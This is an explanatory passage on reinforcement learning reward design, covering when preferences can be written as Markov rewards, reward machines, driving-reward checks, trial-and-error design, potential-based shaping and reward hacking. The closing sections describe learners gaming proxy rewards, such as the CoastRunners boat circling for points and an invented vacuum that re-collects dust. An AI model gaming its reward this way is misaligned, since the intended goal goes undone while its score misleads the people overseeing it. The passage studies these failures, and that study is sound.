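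The pill example violates the fifth condition. Skipping the evening pill is better if the morning pill was taken, but taking it is better if the morning pill was missed. Since $\gamma(t)$ is never negative, no values of it allow both preferences.

Preferences can be written as a Markov reward if and only if they meet all five conditions. The preferences also determine the discount factor, which may differ from step to step. The discount factor is therefore part of the goal. This fits the tank example, where a lower discount factor led to colder water at the deadline.

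### Limits and priorities

It is easy to find a reasonable preference that breaks one of the first four conditions. Suppose a household wants the cheapest hot water it can get, as long as the water is cold on no more than 4% of days on average. It has three policies to choose from:

| Policy | Days with cold water | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Always hot | 0% | €3.00 |
| Timer | 4% | €2.20 |
| Minimal | 8% | €1.00 |

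The household prefers the timer to minimal heating, which exceeds the limit. Now suppose it tosses a coin every morning and, on heads, keeps the water hot all day. Combined with this coin toss, the timer gives 2% cold days for €2.60, and minimal heating gives 4% for €2.00. Both are within the limit, so the household now prefers minimal heating because it is cheaper, a reversal that independence rules out.

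The household's preferences also violate continuity. The household ranks the timer first, always-hot second and minimal third, so continuity requires some mixture of the timer and minimal to be exactly as good as always-hot. No such mixture exists, because even a tiny chance of minimal heating pushes the mixture over the limit. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a similar argument about biological drives that act as minimum requirements. It adds that priorities that vary with the situation are not a problem in themselves, because the state can include the situation.

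The designer might try to replace the limit with a price of $p$ euros for each percentage point of cold days. The totals are then 3.00 for always-hot, 2.20 + 4$p$ for the timer and 1.00 + 8$p$ for minimal heating. The timer beats always-hot only if $p$ is below 0.20, and it beats minimal heating only if $p$ is above 0.30, so no price makes it the best choice. At a price of 0.25, always-hot and minimal heating tie, although the limit allows only one of them.

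Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. If a goal combines several rewards, a single Markov reward can rank all policies the same way only if the goal is equivalent to a fixed weighted sum of those rewards. Apart from trivial cases, that excludes putting safety strictly before cost, maximizing the lowest of several scores, and maximizing one score while keeping another above a threshold. Completeness also excludes goals involving values that can't be compared, as some people think is true of justice and mercy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to give up such goals.

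A defender of the hypothesis could answer that the 4% limit is just a rough way of expressing how much cold showers matter relative to cost. That may be true of a household, but it is less convincing when a contract or regulation sets the limit, because the operator then isn't free to trade it against cost.

Risk aversion can also be hard to write as a reward. A cautious person may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Ranking the options by the expected square root of the return gives the cautious answer, 2.24 against 1.66. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward can produce this ranking if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the reward has to work for every possible sequence of states and actions. Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much the learner has already collected, which the state doesn't include. If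 the designer adds the running total to the state, the reward for each step can be the increase in the total's square root. A step that raises the total from 4 to 9, for example, would earn 1.

A larger state isn't always enough. Some designers subtract a multiple of the variance from the average return. If the multiple is 3, a 10% chance of 1 scores 0.10 − 3 × 0.09 = −0.17, which is worse than a certain 0. But a certain 1 is better than a certain 0, so this ranking violates independence. Adding memory to the state can't turn it into a sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues suggest that a larger state overcomes the problem in a variance example of their own. The larger state can make the right policy optimal in that example, but it can't reproduce the whole ranking.

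### Adding memory to the state

Many everyday instructions depend on the order of events. Suppose a robot starts in cell 3 of a five-cell corridor and has to fetch coffee from cell 1 before going to the office in cell 5. If its state is only its position, a Markov reward has to be the same whether the robot reaches the office with or without coffee. The robot also has to go left in cell 3 the first time and right the second time, which no fixed rule based on position can do. This is state aliasing again, but here the goal causes it, since carrying coffee doesn't change where each move takes the robot.

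Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, solve such problems with a short list of memory conditions and rules for moving between them. This *reward machine* needs two conditions for the coffee task:

- **No coffee yet.** Nothing earns a reward. Reaching the coffee machine switches to the other condition.
- **Has coffee.** Reaching the office earns 1 and ends the task.

The learner's state becomes the pair $(s, u)$, where $s$ is the position and $u$ the memory condition. Rewards are Markov again because the pair contains everything they depend on. The corridor now has ten states instead of five, and the best policy goes left in (3, no coffee) and right in (3, has coffee). The learner itself has to receive $u$. If only the reward program kept track of the coffee, the rewards would be correct, but the robot couldn't choose its direction based on whether it has coffee.

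The same fix works for the pill. The designer splits the evening into two states, depending on whether the patient has already taken the pill. Taking the first pill of the day earns a reward of 1, and taking a second earns −1. Without discounting, both acceptable policies now earn a total of 1 and both unacceptable ones earn 0.

Engineers also write such goals in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about the order of events. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an ordering of policies that reward machines and temporal logic can express but Markov rewards can't. But if nothing is random, a policy either satisfies a temporal logic formula or doesn't, so the formula can't rank three policies from best to worst.

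Memory makes the state space larger. A common version of the simulated office that Toro Icarte and colleagues use has 12 × 9 = 108 positions. Fetching coffee takes two memory conditions, or 216 states. Fetching coffee and mail in either order takes four conditions, or 432 states, and every further item doubles the number, much as each extra variable multiplies the number of cells in a grid. Ten items would need 1,024 conditions and about 110,000 states if they could be fetched in any order, but only 11 conditions if the order were fixed.

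A learner can get by with fewer observations because carrying coffee doesn't change how the robot moves. The program in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* learns the effects of movement once and uses them for every memory condition. It tries each action 39 times in each position but needs only one observation for each memory rule. Ignoring walls, the task with coffee and mail would take 108 × 4 × 39 + 108 × 4 = 17,280 observations. A learner that treats all 432 states as unrelated would need 67,392. In an experiment with a different task on a map of this size, the program matched the best policy after about 24,000 steps, compared with 272,000 for a similar learner that didn't reuse what it learned about movement. The program's table of values still has an entry for every action in every combination of position and memory.

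A reward machine can't express every condition on history, because its memory is finite. It can count up to a fixed limit, but it can't check whether the robot has visited A as often as B over an unlimited period. Rewards for a whole sequence also tend to arrive late. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) notes that such a reward can come as a surprise at the last action, and proposes rewarding partial progress as well.

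### Does a larger state rescue the hypothesis?

Supporters of the hypothesis can reply that the coffee and pill examples only show that the original states were badly chosen. They are right for goals that meet the first four conditions. At the extreme, the state can be the whole history, and the formula for the change in utility then gives a Markov reward.

This reply means that the reward alone doesn't express the goal. The designer has to know what the goal depends on before choosing the state, and two goals in the same office may need different states. Earlier, a state could leave out anything that didn't help to predict what happens next. Now it must include whatever helps to predict rewards as well as movements. If the designer considers only movements, the state will leave out the coffee.

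The extreme case, where the state is the whole history, is also useless for learning from a table. With four actions, there are more than a million sequences of ten. The history grows with every step, so the learner never returns to the same state within an episode and rarely meets it in another. A practical state must be a short summary of the past, and the proof that a reward exists doesn't provide one.

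Other goals can't be written as a reward even if the agent remembers its whole history. The household's 4% limit is an average over all possible outcomes, and a history records only one of them. A counter could enforce a maximum of 14 cold days a year, but that goal is stricter, because the average allows more cold days in an unlucky year.

Skalse and Abate add goals about what the learner *could* do, such as always being able to return to the starting point. No ordinary reward expresses this goal in every environment. In a known environment, the designer can penalize every state with no way back, but someone has to work out which states those are, and the list changes if a door is locked.

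Some reinforcement learning methods go beyond these limits. Skalse and Abate cite algorithms that handle strict priorities or keep one reward above a threshold while maximizing another. A designer with a firm limit on cold water can therefore give the algorithm that limit as a separate constraint instead of looking for a penalty that may not exist. Abel and Ho see a trade-off, since Markov rewards express less than many alternatives but make efficient computation easy.

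## How do designers write a reward function, and where do they go wrong?

Abel and colleagues' method for constructing a reward requires a list of acceptable policies, which designers rarely have. Most designers instead write a formula, train a learner on it, watch what the learner does and edit the formula. The formula may reward success, progress towards success, or several things with a weight on each.

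### Sparse and dense rewards

A *sparse reward* arrives only at rare events. A robot might earn 1 for reaching its goal and 0 at every other step. The designer specifies only the result, so they can't accidentally prescribe a bad method, but the learner may never reach the goal. If a task takes ten correct moves in a row, with four possible actions at each move, random behaviour succeeds about once in a million attempts. A Q-learning table initialized to zero doesn't change until the first success.

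A *dense reward* arrives at most steps. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a set of simulated navigation tasks, combines dense and sparse rewards. At every step, the robot receives a reward equal to the reduction in its distance from the goal multiplied by a constant, and it gets a bonus on arrival. The per-step reward is negative when the robot moves away, so even a robot that wanders at random gets some information from each step.

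That information can temporarily mislead the learner. In mountain car, a distance reward penalizes the necessary detour up the left-hand slope because it leads away from the goal. The total reward for a successful run is still positive, since the car ends up closer to the goal than it started, but the learner has to get through the penalties before it can discover this.

A reward at every step may also give no information about which direction is better. In mountain car, the usual reward is −1 per step whichever way the car moves. This reward does encourage exploration if the learner's value table starts at zero, because the value of each action it tries drops below the values of the untried ones.

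Rewarding intermediate steps that look useful is riskier. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot that should score goals and gets an extra reward for reaching the ball. If the reward is 1 for a goal and 0.01 for a touch, a robot that touches the ball 200 times gets twice as much reward as one that scores once.

### Sums and products of several terms

In a weighted sum, such as the helicopter reward with its penalty on voltage swings, a learner can make up for a bad result on one term with a good result on another. *Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for the robot simulator Isaac Sim, shows this with a wheeled robot that should drive in a commanded direction. One reward adds the robot's forward speed to its alignment, which is 1 when the robot faces the commanded direction, 0 when it faces at a right angle to it and −1 when it faces the opposite way. Driving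 at speed 1 at a right angle to the commanded direction earns 1 + 0 = 1, the same as standing still while facing the right way, which earns 0 + 1 = 1.

Isaac Sim's documentation compares a sum to a logical "or" and suggests multiplying the terms to get an "and". Both of those half-successes now earn 0, and driving forward in the right direction earns 1. But a robot that faces the opposite way and drives backwards also earns 1, because its speed and alignment are both −1. The trained robots learned to reverse whenever the command pointed behind them. That may be fine for this robot, but it would be a problem for one whose only camera faces forward.

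Designers can also leave terms out on purpose. The Farama Foundation, which maintains a simulator for highway driving, prefers a reward that is as simple as possible. It does not directly reward a car for keeping a safe distance, because a car that learns to avoid collisions should keep its distance anyway in case the vehicle in front brakes. This can work only if the penalty for a collision is large enough.

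### The price of a crash

Suppose a car earns 1 for every kilometre and loses 100 for every crash. If it crashes once in $n$ kilometres, its average reward per kilometre is

$$1 - \frac{100}{n}$$

This is zero at $n = 100$. A parked car also earns zero, so under this reward, staying at home and crashing once per 100 km are equally good. The designer may have picked 100 because it sounded like a large number, but that choice fixes a trade-off between distance and crashes.

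People crash much less often. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, compared rewards like this one with US estimates of police-reported crashes. Their comparison implies that a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about once every 2,000 km. They estimate that alcohol multiplies the crash rate by 37, so sober drivers of that age would crash roughly once every 75,000 km. At that rate, the penalty would have to be about 75,000 instead of 100 to make driving no better than parking. This figure excludes bumps that nobody reports to the police, but even with ten of those for every reported crash, these sober drivers would go nearly 7,000 km between collisions.

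The indifference point doesn't predict how often the trained car will crash, since each crash still costs it something. It affects which risks are worth taking. Here are three invented policies, compared over one hour:

| Policy | Distance | Kilometres per crash | Expected reward at −100 per crash | Expected reward at −75,000 per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 km | No crashes | 0 | 0 |
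| Drive slowly | 30 km | 10,000 | 29.7 | −195 |
| Drive fast | 60 km | 1,000 | 54 | −4,440 |

With the smaller penalty, the fast policy scores highest even though it crashes 20 times as often per hour. With the larger penalty, staying parked is the best of the three policies, and remains so until the learner can drive 75,000 km between crashes. A beginner can't, so it may learn to stay parked and never get the practice it needs.

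Knox and colleagues take this main argument for lenient penalties seriously. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its proper value. The low penalty then only helps the agent learn early on, and the final reward reflects the risk that people would accept.

### Eight checks on published driving rewards

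Knox and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into eight checks a designer can make before or after training. They applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, all from established conferences and journals, and studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

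| Check | What Knox and colleagues found or gave as an example |
|---|---|
| Payments for a style of driving instead of a result | Clearly present in 13 of 19 papers |
| A ranking of two drives that people would reverse | 7 of 9 rewards prefer crashing halfway to staying parked |
| Too much tolerance for risk | The other 2 accept a crash every 1.02 km and every 0.11 km |
| A loophole that a trained policy has found | A racing car that always kept to the middle of the track |
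| A missing outcome | Passenger comfort, without which hard braking costs nothing |
| An outcome counted twice | Separate penalties for collisions and for repairs |
| Tuning by watching the learner | All 8 research groups that described their process |
| An incomplete published description | 9 of 10 papers |

The ranking check needs only a few lines of arithmetic. One of the rewards came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and gives 1 for each metre of progress, 0.05 for each km/h of added speed, and penalties for damage and for leaving the lane. On a 1 km trip at 60 km/h, a successful drive earns 1,000 + 3 = 1,003. A car that fully leaves its lane and hits something halfway earns 500 + 3 − 2 = 501, where the 2 is the lane penalty. Destroying the car completely subtracts another 0.00002, the same as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The parked car earns 0, so crashing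 ranks well above staying parked.

The reward can still be useful for training because a crash ends the episode. The car then loses the 500 in reward it could still have earned, so finishing the trip remains the best outcome. The fault appears when the safe choice is to drive less or not at all, for example in thick fog.

The reward that did best on the risk check comes from a system called LeTS-Drive, which steers a car slowly through crowds. It has no payment for arriving. Every tenth of a second costs 0.1, every acceleration or braking action costs 0.1, and a collision at $v$ metres per second costs $1{,}000\,(v^2 + 0.5)$. With the system's own average speed, a successful 40-metre trip totals −31, standing still until the time limit of 120 seconds totals −120, and a crash halfway totals about −2,342. (Knox and colleagues print −516 for the crash, which leaves out the speed term, but their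 final result agrees with the full formula.) If $p$ is the share of trips that succeed, driving and standing still are equally good when

$$-31.4\,p - 2{,}342\,(1-p) = -120, \qquad p = 0.962$$

That is 25 successful trips for each failed one, or a collision every 1.02 km. The time limit affects this rate as much as the collision penalty does. If standing still lasted 240 seconds, its penalty would be 240, and driving with a collision every 0.42 km would score as well as standing still under the same formula.

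Some of these comparisons are rough. The average speed in the LeTS-Drive calculation is a walking pace, so its collisions aren't comparable with most collisions reported to police. One of the seven rewards that score a crash higher than staying parked comes from a racing game, where that may be reasonable. Knox and colleagues also had to assume speeds and route lengths that several papers don't give. But these assumptions would have to be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more for the two best rewards to meet human standards.

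The checks are harder to pass than they look. Suppose the designer rewards a taxi for the fraction of each route it completes. A taxi that drops every passenger halfway then earns the same reward on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest in advance, though most passengers would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms share a unit. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of death costs $11.60. Other outcomes, such as a passenger's fright at late braking, have no official price.

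### Designing by trial and error

All eight groups that answered Knox and colleagues' questions had adjusted their rewards until the trained car drove acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people design a reward to see how trial and error affects the result. The participants came from four US research universities. Most were doctoral students, and all had used reinforcement learning in research or taken a thorough course in it.

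The task was a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The player is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step and must return to the water to drink. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the score is the number of steps without hunger. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Participants had an hour to choose these numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings. The ten best results earned a $10 bonus.

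A reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have been correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of the participants added something to encourage useful behaviour, such as a reward for not being thirsty. Each participant tried about four reward functions. Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward function by planning, so a bad result couldn't be due to a weak learning algorithm. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the reward functions led to as good a score as the correct one, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. The other 53% rewarded a different task in at least some layouts.

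One participant reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and worst to be both, and that avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. This led to the following reward:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps from the water. A trip that goes well earns 9 × 0.3 on the way there, about 9 × 1 while eating and 9 × (−1) on the thirsty way back, which averages about 0.1 per step. Many trips earn less because thirst returns before the player arrives. Staying at the water earns up to 0.3 per step.

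Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the participants had the same habit of ranking the states by how good they are and giving each a matching number. Only 30% mentioned that the learner adds up the rewards, so the time it spends in a state also matters. A mildly good state that the learner can stay in indefinitely may be worth more than an excellent one that is hard to reach.

A correct reward can work with one algorithm and fail with another. Booth and colleagues trained three standard algorithms on every reward tried by the 22 participants who had tested several and whose final choice worked in at least the easy layouts. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a reward the participant had rejected did clearly better than the final choice with at least one of the algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that gave about 28 hunger-free steps per episode during training and submitted one that gave 0.2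 with the same algorithm. The submitted reward used much larger numbers, with a maximum of 100 instead of 1, which may have been the cause. As with the helicopter's voltages, a change of units can make an algorithm's default settings unsuitable.

The 68% figure depends on a fairly loose definition. An average difference of four steps per episode, out of 200, was enough to count, and so was a difference with only one of the three algorithms. The bonus also gave participants a reason to fit the reward to their own algorithm. Still, the result shows that a reward from one project may work badly in another, and that a comparison of two algorithms is unfair if somebody tuned the reward on one of them.

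A larger experiment without participants supports this. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning on 5,196 rewards for the same game, leaving out only the obviously wrong ones. They ranked the rewards by score, then changed one setting and ranked them again. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement between rankings was 0.07 for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 for two learning rates. With one of the rewards, the player avoided hunger on about 6 steps per episode at the higher discount factor and about 47 at the lower one.

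Some of that disagreement is expected, because the discount factor can change which policy is best, as it did for the hot-water tank. The second figure is more worrying, because the learning rate has no effect on which policy is best. In a further test, the best of 107 reward functions for two of the four algorithms was the plain one that gives 1 for each step without hunger.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

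A *shaping reward* is an extra reward that speeds up learning without being part of the goal. The reward for quenching thirst was one, and so are most of the driving rewards in the first row of Knox and colleagues' table. The best-known failure comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their learner had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. It chose among nine actions, and they had divided its state into 3,456 cells. An untrained rider falls over long before reaching the goal, so a reward for arrival alone would not have worked. They therefore rewarded the learner for approaching the goal but did not penalize it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

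A made-up example shows why. Suppose the bicycle starts 100 m from the goal and covers 10 m per step. On a four-step lap, its distance from the goal changes from 100 m to 90, 80, 90 and back to 100. A reward of 1 per metre of approach gives 10 + 10 + 0 + 0 = 20 per lap. Riding straight to the goal gives 100 and ends the episode, so without discounting, six laps are worth more (120). With $\gamma = 0.99$, circling forever is worth 505 and riding straight to the goal is worth 96. Unless arriving adds a reward of more than about 450, circling is the best policy, and a better learning algorithm would only find it sooner.

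Penalizing the agent for moving away from the goal at the same rate removes nearly all of the gain from circling. Without discounting, each lap then gives a total reward of 10 + 10 − 10 − 10 = 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, circling forever is worth 10, because the rewards come before the penalties and are discounted less. Riding to the goal is still worth 96.

### An addition that leaves the best policy unchanged

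Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that removes the distortion completely. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the learner receives its normal reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The proof consists of adding up these extra rewards along a path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ with the usual discounting:

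$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big]$$

Every potential between the two ends appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum collapses like a folding telescope:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

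If the task never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero and $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. That number depends on where the path starts and on nothing the learner does afterwards. For any action $a$ in a state $s$, the true value therefore changes to

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

All actions in $s$ lose the same amount, so the best one stays the best.

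For the bicycle, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the four steps of a lap earn:

| Step | Shaping reward | After discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m → 90 m | 100 − 0.99 × 90 = 10.9 | 10.90 |
| 90 m → 80 m | 90 − 0.99 × 80 = 10.8 | 10.69 |
| 80 m → 90 m | 80 − 0.99 × 90 = −9.1 | −8.92 |
| 90 m → 100 m | 90 − 0.99 × 100 = −9.0 | −8.73 |

The lap as a whole earns 3.94, which looks like a profit. But a rider that simply waits at 100 m gets 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1 per step, and four steps of waiting also come to 3.94 after discounting. Circling has no advantage over doing nothing. Over the long run, all three behaviours earn the same total under this form of shaping:

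| Extra reward | Circling forever | Riding to the goal | Waiting forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per metre of approach, no charge for retreat | 505 | 96 | 0 |
| 1 per metre of approach, −1 per metre of retreat | 10 | 96 | 0 |
| Potential-based, with minus the distance as potential | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Only the reward for arrival can now separate them, as the designer intended. The ride to the goal also ranks first in the middle row, but because of an extra preference added to the reward. In a task where arriving isn't always right, that preference could change which ride ranks first.

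*Policy Invariance* also contains a partial converse. If nobody knows the transition probabilities, potential-based rewards are the only additions guaranteed to preserve the best policy. For any other addition, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy look best. Such an addition may be harmless in a particular environment, and many of the driving rewards probably were. But none of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely came with a separate statement of the unshaped goal or any argument that the additions were safe.

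*Reward Shaping* (2025), a set of course notes, traces a similar result back to Evan Porteus in 1975. It adds that potential-based shaping also preserves the gap in value between any policy and the best one, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. This addresses Skalse and Abate's concern about imperfect policies.

### When episodes end

In an episode that ends after $T$ steps, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains in the shaping total and depends on where the learner stops. Suppose the designer prefers positive potentials and uses 100 minus the distance to the goal in metres, which gives the start a potential of 0. A rider that stays upright forever gets a shaping total of 0, but one that falls 20 m from the goal after eight steps gets $0.99^8 \times 80 = 74$. If the original reward penalizes a fall by less than that, the rider scores higher by crashing near the goal than by staying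 upright.

Designers can fix this by setting the potential to zero when the episode ends, whatever the final state, so that every path again has the same shaping total. *Reward Shaping* includes this correction as a separate condition on the last step and also covers potentials that change over time. The potential can therefore depend on the number of steps left in a task with a deadline, such as the hot-water tank.

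The correction can mislead an untrained learner, though. If the potential is 100 minus the distance, a rider 10 m from the goal has a potential of 90, and the step that takes it to the goal now carries a shaping reward of −90. In the long run this doesn't change which action is best, because every other action there also has its value reduced by 90. But a table that starts at zero doesn't contain those reductions yet, so arriving looks worse than the other actions at first. If the potential is minus the distance instead, arriving earns 10, but a fall 20 m from the goal immediately earns 20. Adding a constant to the potential never changes the best policy, but it can change what an untrained learner tries next.

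### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem doesn't cover how fast the program learns. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain this limit. It proves that, given the same experience, a learner that starts with a table of zeros and receives shaping rewards makes exactly the same updates as one that receives no shaping rewards but starts with $\Phi(s)$ in every entry for state $s$.

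It is enough to check one step. Write $Q$ for the first learner's table and suppose the second learner's table is still $Q + \Phi$. The second learner's error is

$$r + \gamma\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\Big] - \Big[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\Big]$$

Moving the potentials to the front gives

$$r + \big[\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

which is the first learner's error with its shaping reward included. Both tables change by the same amount, so they still differ by $\Phi$ after the update, and after every later one. If the learners choose actions by comparing values within a state, they also behave alike.

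A potential is therefore a first guess at the values. It speeds up learning if it is accurate, but otherwise the learner needs time to correct it through experience. In mountain car, a potential based on distance would initially make backing up the left-hand slope look like a step in the wrong direction. The learner would still find the right policy if it kept exploring, but perhaps later than without shaping. The best possible potential is the true value of each state. The learner can then find the best action by looking one step ahead, because the right choice always has a shaped value of 0 and every worse choice has a negative one. A designer who knew those values would already have solved the problem, so real potentials are usually rough estimates such as the straight-line distance to the goal.

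## What does a learner do with a reward that is slightly wrong?

Several of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues checked contained errors but still produced good behaviour. Whether an error does harm depends on which policies the learner finds.

The learner receives a *proxy reward*, a reward function that stands in for the *intended goal*. The intended goal is what the designer wants, whether or not it is written down. *Reward hacking* means gaining proxy reward in a way that fails or harms the intended goal. Researchers usually measure it by inventing a task in which they can write the goal as a second reward function, the *true reward*, and hide it from the learner.

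### A vacuum cleaner rewarded by the gram

A textbook example, with invented numbers, is a robot vacuum cleaner that has an hour to clean a room containing 100 g of dust. The designer wants a clean floor but can only weigh the dust that enters the bin, so the robot gets a reward of 1 for each gram it collects.

| Policy | Dust collected (proxy reward) | Dust removed from the room (goal) |
|---|---|---|
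| Stay in the dock | 0 g | 0 g |
| Wander at random | 40 g | 40 g |
| Sweep in rows | 95 g | 95 g |
| Collect 50 g, then empty the bin and collect it again ten times | 550 g | 50 g |

The dust collected equals the dust removed plus the dust collected more than once. For the first three policies the second term is zero, so the proxy matches the goal, and a designer who tested only those three would find nothing wrong. But the policy with the highest proxy reward leaves half the dust on the floor.

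More search makes this outcome more likely. Suppose one policy in 10,000 empties the bin on purpose, and training consists of trying random policies and keeping the one with the highest score. After 100 tries, the chance of having found such a policy is 1%, and the robot probably still sweeps. After 10,000 tries it is 63%, and after 100,000 it is almost certain. Real learners don't search at random, and they may find such a policy sooner because even one accidental spill earns extra reward.

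*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward in a similar way for systems trained on people's ratings:

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

Here $q$ is how acceptable an output really is, and $s$ is a spurious feature that also earns reward. Even a large $\alpha$ may not be enough if $s$ can grow much further than $q$. The vacuum cleaner can remove at most 100 g of dust, but it can collect the same dust again as often as time allows.

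Subtracting 1 for each gram released would fix this reward, since the last policy would then earn 550 − 500 = 50. But the designer would have to anticipate that behaviour and fit a sensor to detect it.

### The boat in CoastRunners

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe a real case, in which a learner played the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced.

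The learner found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach the targets just after they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based, which would put the boat in the same class as the circling bicycle. But Randløv and Alstrøm added their reward to speed up learning, while the boat's reward was the game's own score. That score probably works well enough for people because they want to win the race anyway.

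### The same rewards with more capable learners

If more search makes hacking more likely, a more capable learner may do worse with the same reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in four simulations: traffic with some self-driving cars, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxies for the true reward, each of which gives the right terms the wrong weights, uses a different measure for the same idea, or measures the right thing in only part of the system. They then trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

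| Simulation | Change in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No | |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Weights | No | |
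| COVID-19 | No political cost | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | Measure | No | |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost | Measure | Yes | No |

In the third row, the clearest case, smaller networks let the self-driving cars merge onto the highway, which slightly slowed the traffic already there. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the merging cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed. To illustrate with invented numbers, if all 20 cars drive at 90 km/h after a merge, the average is 90. If one car waits on the ramp and the other 19 drive at 100, the average is 95, even though the waiting car never arrives.

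Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways. In Riverraid, when the proxy reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had done no harm with that proxy. In the COVID-19 simulation, more testing gave the learner better information but slightly lowered the true reward. In the traffic task, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. Coarse quantization usually lowers performance, but in this case it kept the learner away from some harmful policies.

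Pan and colleagues built the proxies to be wrong, so five failures out of nine doesn't estimate how often rewards fail in practice. Some of the true rewards are also open to dispute. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy reward is based on the patient's health risk and the true reward on monetary cost. The larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar at a higher total cost, which many patients would call an improvement.

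The sudden drops in true reward matter more than the number of hacking cases, because a designer who had seen the true reward stay steady as the networks grew would have had little warning. Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward would not have helped either, since it was positive in most of the cases where hacking occurred. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each of their detectors scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, compared with 50% for guessing.

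### When is a proxy impossible to hack?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that are safe however the learner searches. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if some two policies satisfy

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

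If no such policies exist, the pair is *unhackable*, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

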